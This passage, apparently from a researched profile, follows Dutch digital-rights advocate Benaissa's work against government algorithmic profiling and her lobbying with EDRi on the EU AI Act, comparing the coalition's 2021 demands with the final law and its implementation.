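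The evidence so far supports Benaissa's case for stopping any system whose agency cannot show that it works and does not discriminate better than it supports a permanent end to all government profiling. The Rathenau Instituut warned in *Non discriminatie bij algoritmes* (2022) that the demand that algorithms never discriminate is hard to meet.

### Where policy stands

The government is keeping risk selection. In a letter of 12 June 2026, state secretary Eric van der Burg called risk selection tools valuable and promised stronger safeguards, which would be phased in because agencies need time. He was responding to a study of public agencies by two research firms. The agencies reported that an employee always examines a selected file before any decision with legal consequences. They had begun testing for discrimination but did not yet do so routinely, and their decisions did not mention that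 risk selection had played a part. So by their own account, they did not yet fully meet the regulator's conditions on testing and openness. The study was too limited to describe government agencies in general.

Parliament had already asked, in a motion in Tweede Kamer's *Inzet algoritmes en data-ethiek binnen de rijksoverheid* (2025), for agencies to tell people whenever risk selection had preceded a decision and how they could object or complain. Van der Burg referred the matter to an ongoing review of administrative law. He also announced research into whether a specific legal basis would protect people better and promised a separate cabinet response to the state commission.

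The Six Dijkstra–Kathmann bill has been through no recorded stage beyond public consultation, so testing under it is not yet compulsory.

In the autumn the dispute moved to UWV, the agency that pays unemployment and disability benefits. On 8 October 2026 two members of parliament, Bamenga and Neijenhuis, asked ministers about press reports of discrimination in its enforcement department, and how long it had used country of origin and pregnancy as risk characteristics (*De berichtgeving over discriminatie bij de afdeling Handhaving van UWV*, 2026). A week later the social affairs minister, Vijlbrief, replied that he needed more time to consult those involved (*Uitstel beantwoording vragen van de leden Bamenga en Neijenhuis over de berichtgeving*, 2026).

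## How has she worked with European Digital Rights, and where has she spoken in public?

Benaissa worked with European Digital Rights (EDRi), the network to which Bits of Freedom belongs, on the campaign over the EU's AI Act. The clearest evidence is Amnesty International's *EU’s AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (3 April 2024), a joint assessment of the law that lists eleven contributors, including Benaissa for Bits of Freedom and Ella Jakubowska for EDRi. It also includes thanks to a "core group" that had worked on the Act for more than three years, without naming its members. The campaign's main public statement, from 2021, lists only organisations.

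### The letter to the ministries

A letter of 4 June 2021 shows her own part most clearly. Benaissa and her colleague Lotte Houwing signed it for Bits of Freedom (2021) and sent it to the ministries of the interior, justice and economic affairs, hoping to influence them before the Netherlands responded to the European Commission's proposal.

The proposal sorted AI systems by risk, with bans on a few uses, duties for high-risk systems and few requirements for the rest. Benaissa and Houwing agreed that some uses should be banned but thought the conditions and exceptions greatly weakened the bans. The draft banned manipulation, and the exploitation of weaknesses linked to age or disability, only if harm followed or was likely. They replied that such practices are harmful in themselves, and that the burden of proving damage would fall on people who may be vulnerable and who know less than the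 system's owner. Much ordinary advertising also tries to influence people, so a ban without a harm threshold needs another way to tell manipulation from persuasion, and the letter doesn't include one.

They also objected that the proposed ban on biometric surveillance (recognising people by their faces or other bodily features) covered only real-time identification by law enforcement. Benaissa and Houwing asked how much time could pass between recording a face and matching it before a system stopped counting as real-time. They wanted complete bans on manipulation, the exploitation of vulnerabilities, social scoring (judging people's trustworthiness by tracking their behaviour) and biometric surveillance in public spaces.

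Their other main concern was that the draft required too little explanation. An organisation that used an AI system had to be able to interpret its results, but did not have to be able to check whether they were correct and lawful. The people affected would at most learn that they were dealing with AI.

Benaissa's name is also in the letterhead of a position paper that Bits of Freedom (2021) addressed to the European Commission on 5 August. The paper repeated the complaint about the burden of proof. The letterhead shows that she was a contact for the organisation's work on the Act, but it is weaker evidence of authorship than a signature.

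### The coalition's demands

On 30 November 2021, 115 organisations called on the EU to put fundamental rights first in the Act. EDRi and Bits of Freedom were among the ten groups that drafted the statement, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Civil society calls on the EU to put fundamental rights first*.

The coalition criticised the draft for assigning systems to risk categories in advance. The danger of a system also depends on where and how someone uses it, so the coalition wanted lawmakers to be able to update every category later. It also wanted duties for the organisations that use AI, known as deployers in the final law, as well as for the companies that supply it. A supplier may not know which neighbourhood or group of claimants a city will apply the software to.

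Some of the proposed changes concerned the profiling that Benaissa opposes in the Netherlands. In the full text, published by Amnesty International (2021), the coalition asked lawmakers to extend the ban on social scoring to harmful social profiling already in use in Europe, including by private companies. It also wanted the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities to cover characteristics such as ethnic origin, economic status and migration status.

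### Two letters to parliament

Bits of Freedom put similar demands to the Dutch parliament twice, and neither text has a personal signature. The first, a position paper by Bits of Freedom (2021) dated 26 November, was for a round-table discussion on 8 December. In it, the organisation asked members to press for unconditional bans on exploiting vulnerabilities, on social scoring and on biometric surveillance in public spaces. It also called for a budget of at least €66 million for the Dutch Data Protection Authority in 2025. The government later planned €35 million for 2027, little more than half that amount.

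In the second, a letter of 26 April 2022 to the committee for digital affairs, Bits of Freedom (2022) focused on transparency, legal protection and biometric surveillance, and attached amendments on the first two. It also warned of a gap in the GDPR, which applies only to personal data. An organisation can build a profile without such data, and the GDPR applies only once someone links the profile to a person. That person then needs to know how the profile was built, but the GDPR may not cover that earlier stage.

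Benaissa probably helped write this letter. Its passage on transparency repeats almost word for word the one she and Houwing had signed in 2021, and she had described a similar gap in the GDPR to the Senate in February 2022. But colleagues often reuse each other's text, so the credit belongs to the organisation.

The Senate also sent the Commission questions about the bans, the risk categories and the lack of legal protection. Bits of Freedom welcomed them as reflecting concerns it had also expressed, though this doesn't show that it had persuaded the senators. In EDRi's *The European Commission does not sufficiently understand the need*, Bits of Freedom reported that the Commission still wanted to limit the biometric ban to real-time identification by police.

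### What the coalition won and lost

Benaissa described the lobbying in CIVICUS's *AI regulation*, an undated interview she gave after the European Parliament adopted its version of the Act in June 2023 and before the final negotiations ended. She said that Bits of Freedom and other groups had drafted amendments together and discussed them with members of the European and Dutch parliaments. She said their achievements included mandatory impact assessments, a database of AI systems, and a ban on biometric identification both in real time and afterwards.

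Negotiators dropped the ban on identifying people afterwards. The table compares the main demands of 2021 with the coalition's reading of the nearly final text of 6 March 2024.

| Demand in 2021 | Result in 2024, according to the coalition |
|---|---|
| Ban all remote biometric identification in public spaces | Partial ban on live facial recognition; no ban on identification afterwards |
| Ban emotion recognition | Ban at work and in education, but not for police and migration authorities |
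| Ban the prediction of future crime | Partial ban |
| Ban profiling and risk assessment in migration | No ban that has any real effect in migration |
| Make deployers assess the effects on fundamental rights and publish the results | Assessment required, but no explicit duty to prevent harm; police and migration authorities need not publish |
| Make deployers register high-risk systems publicly | Required of public authorities but not private companies; police and migration authorities use a closed section |
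| Give people a right to an explanation and to go to court | Right to an explanation and to complain to a supervisor, with doubts about how well either will work |
| Make all AI accessible to people with disabilities | Required for high-risk systems only |

In the assessment, the coalition took credit for convincing the EU institutions to require impact assessments and registration by deployers. It campaigned for both but gave no evidence to separate its influence from that of others who wanted the same things.

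The exceptions for police and migration authorities are the most serious loss for Benaissa's cause. The closed register leaves people who suspect a police or border system in much the same position as the parents in the childcare benefits scandal. Article 85 of the adopted Act lets any person or legal entity complain to a national supervisor if they have grounds to think that someone has broken its rules, so a group such as Bits of Freedom can file complaints itself. The coalition was therefore too pessimistic when it complained that the Act did not enable public interest organisations to do this.

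Lawmakers defended the milder rules for identifying people after the fact by arguing that the extra time reduces the harm. The extra time does help if an independent reviewer uses it to refuse an unjustified search, but it doesn't reduce the number of people whose faces the police can search. Bits of Freedom had told parliament that the technology turns every ordinary camera into a potential facial recognition camera. The coalition's objection is therefore sound where independent review is weak. It feared that the mere suspicion of any crime might be enough to allow a search.

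### Since the Act came into force

The bans took effect in February 2025, and rules for generative AI, such as ChatGPT, followed in August. In *Halfway through the Implementation of the AI Regulation?* (2025), published without a byline, Bits of Freedom regretted the number of exceptions to the bans.

In March 2025, Hungary changed its law to permit live facial recognition against protesters, including people attending Budapest Pride, and for minor offences. In *One year of the AI Act*, EDRi argued that this does not meet the Act's criteria and complained that EU lawmakers had not intervened. It was more positive about the Commission's guidelines on banned AI, which it said mostly put fundamental rights first and narrowed what governments can call national security. The coalition had considered national security one of the Act's largest loopholes.

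EDRi also called for further national bans where the Act allows them. That would be a change of direction for Benaissa, who told the senators in 2022 that a Dutch law on AI alone would not be very effective.

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply in full by August 2026. Bits of Freedom joined EDRi in urging the Commission to keep to that timetable, and in July 2025 the Commission confirmed that it would. By the end of that year, however, it had proposed another regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI. A Dutch parliamentary committee decided on 5 March 2026 to examine what the proposal would mean for fundamental rights, according to the Staten-Generaal's *Brief van de tijdelijke commissie Grondrechten en Constitutionele toetsing* (2026). The high-risk duties may therefore not apply at the end of 2026, despite the original date.

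### Privacy as a gatekeeper

Benaissa makes her broadest case for privacy in an essay on Article 7 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects private and family life, home and communications. The essay appeared in September 2023 in a collection from the Digital Freedom Fund (2023), which supports court cases on digital rights.

Benaissa's essay in Digital Freedom Fund's *Digital Rights are Charter Rights* begins with equality. She writes that people are equal but not identical, so they need space to explore, make mistakes and change their minds without interference. Privacy provides part of that space, and profiling takes some of it away by treating a complicated person as a stereotype.

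She calls privacy a "gatekeeper" for other human rights. An organisation that processes data on someone's religion or ethnicity may then treat that person unequally or restrict their freedom of religion. Privacy law can prevent this harm by stopping the processing.

Her main example is the childcare benefits scandal. The tax authority counted nationality against parents and also treated people who had donated to mosques as a higher risk. People with higher benefits, who tended to have low incomes, were more likely to come under suspicion too. A Muslim parent with a low income and a non-Dutch background could therefore be disadvantaged in three ways. Benaissa draws on Kimberlé Crenshaw, the American legal scholar who described in 1989 how several forms of discrimination can combine. The damage then spread to other Charter rights, such as the presumption of innocence, social security and the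 protection of children. She notes that the authorities took 2,090 children of affected parents into care between 2015 and 2022, though this figure doesn't show how many would have stayed at home without the scandal.

The government had argued that profiling serves the public interest because it helps detect fraud. Benaissa responds by citing the SyRI judgment, in which the court required a fair balance between fighting fraud and respecting private life. The judges applied the European Convention on Human Rights rather than the Charter, but the Convention protects private life in similar terms.

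The gatekeeper argument works well for nationality, where unlawful processing came before discrimination, but less well for income. A tax authority has to know how much benefit it pays each family, so privacy law would not stop it from holding that information, which it could still use to single out poor families. Equality law has to deal with that case. Privacy law can even make it harder for an agency to test its system for ethnic discrimination.

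### What historical data leave out

Benaissa has also discussed AI and the law on a podcast by Future Based. The episode is undated, and its published notes list subjects and times but not her answers. The subjects include political targeting, missing data and what might happen "if we start learning from historical data to improve the future". The author listing for the June 2026 article by Benaissa and Dallinga names *NRC* and *de Volkskrant* as outlets for her work but gives no titles or dates.

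She spoke at length about historical data at her Senate hearing on 4 February 2022. According to the Eerste Kamer transcript, she told the senators that an agency relying on skewed police figures ends up "predicting the past in the future". She repeated her argument about these figures in her 2023 paper for Bits of Freedom.

Police records can also make discrimination look rarer than it is. Benaissa cited a television documentary, broadcast the evening before, about a Turkish family in the village of Giethoorn who tried to report discrimination to the police. The police dismissed it as mischief and did not record a complaint. Anti-discrimination organisations had told Bits of Freedom that this happened in other cases too. This error is harder to correct than the one caused by uneven policing, because nobody counts the complaints that the police don't record.

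Benaissa was sceptical of human review as a remedy. She said organisations often introduce algorithms because their staff have too much work, so an employee checking the results is tempted to press "the big OK button" and move on. Others may lack the expertise to see what went wrong. She cited no study of how reviewers behave, but the incentive she described is plausible. If an agency promises that a person always looks at each file, it is therefore reasonable to ask how much time staff have to do so.

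The hardest question for her came from Henk Jan Meijer, a senator and former mayor of Zwolle. His city surveyed more than 10,000 residents every two years, combined their answers with police and social service data, and sent youth workers to the areas that were falling behind. He asked how she would regulate data that a city uses to help people. Benaissa agreed that most officials mean well but said the effects can be the opposite of what they intend, so a city should examine possible harm to people and to democracy before it starts. This is sensible, but she didn't say what harm the Zwolle survey might do or whether it would pass that test.

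She was more hopeful when the chair, Ruard Ganzevoort, asked whether AI could reduce discrimination, for example by telling police officers when they had just stopped the fourth person of the same type that day. Benaissa said this could very well work, but she had doubts about the people who would commission such a system and decide what it should achieve. She wanted it to go through the same human rights test as any other system. The podcast was part of a project with a similar idea, Inverse Surveillance AI, which explored how AI could monitor organisations so that they act in citizens' interests.
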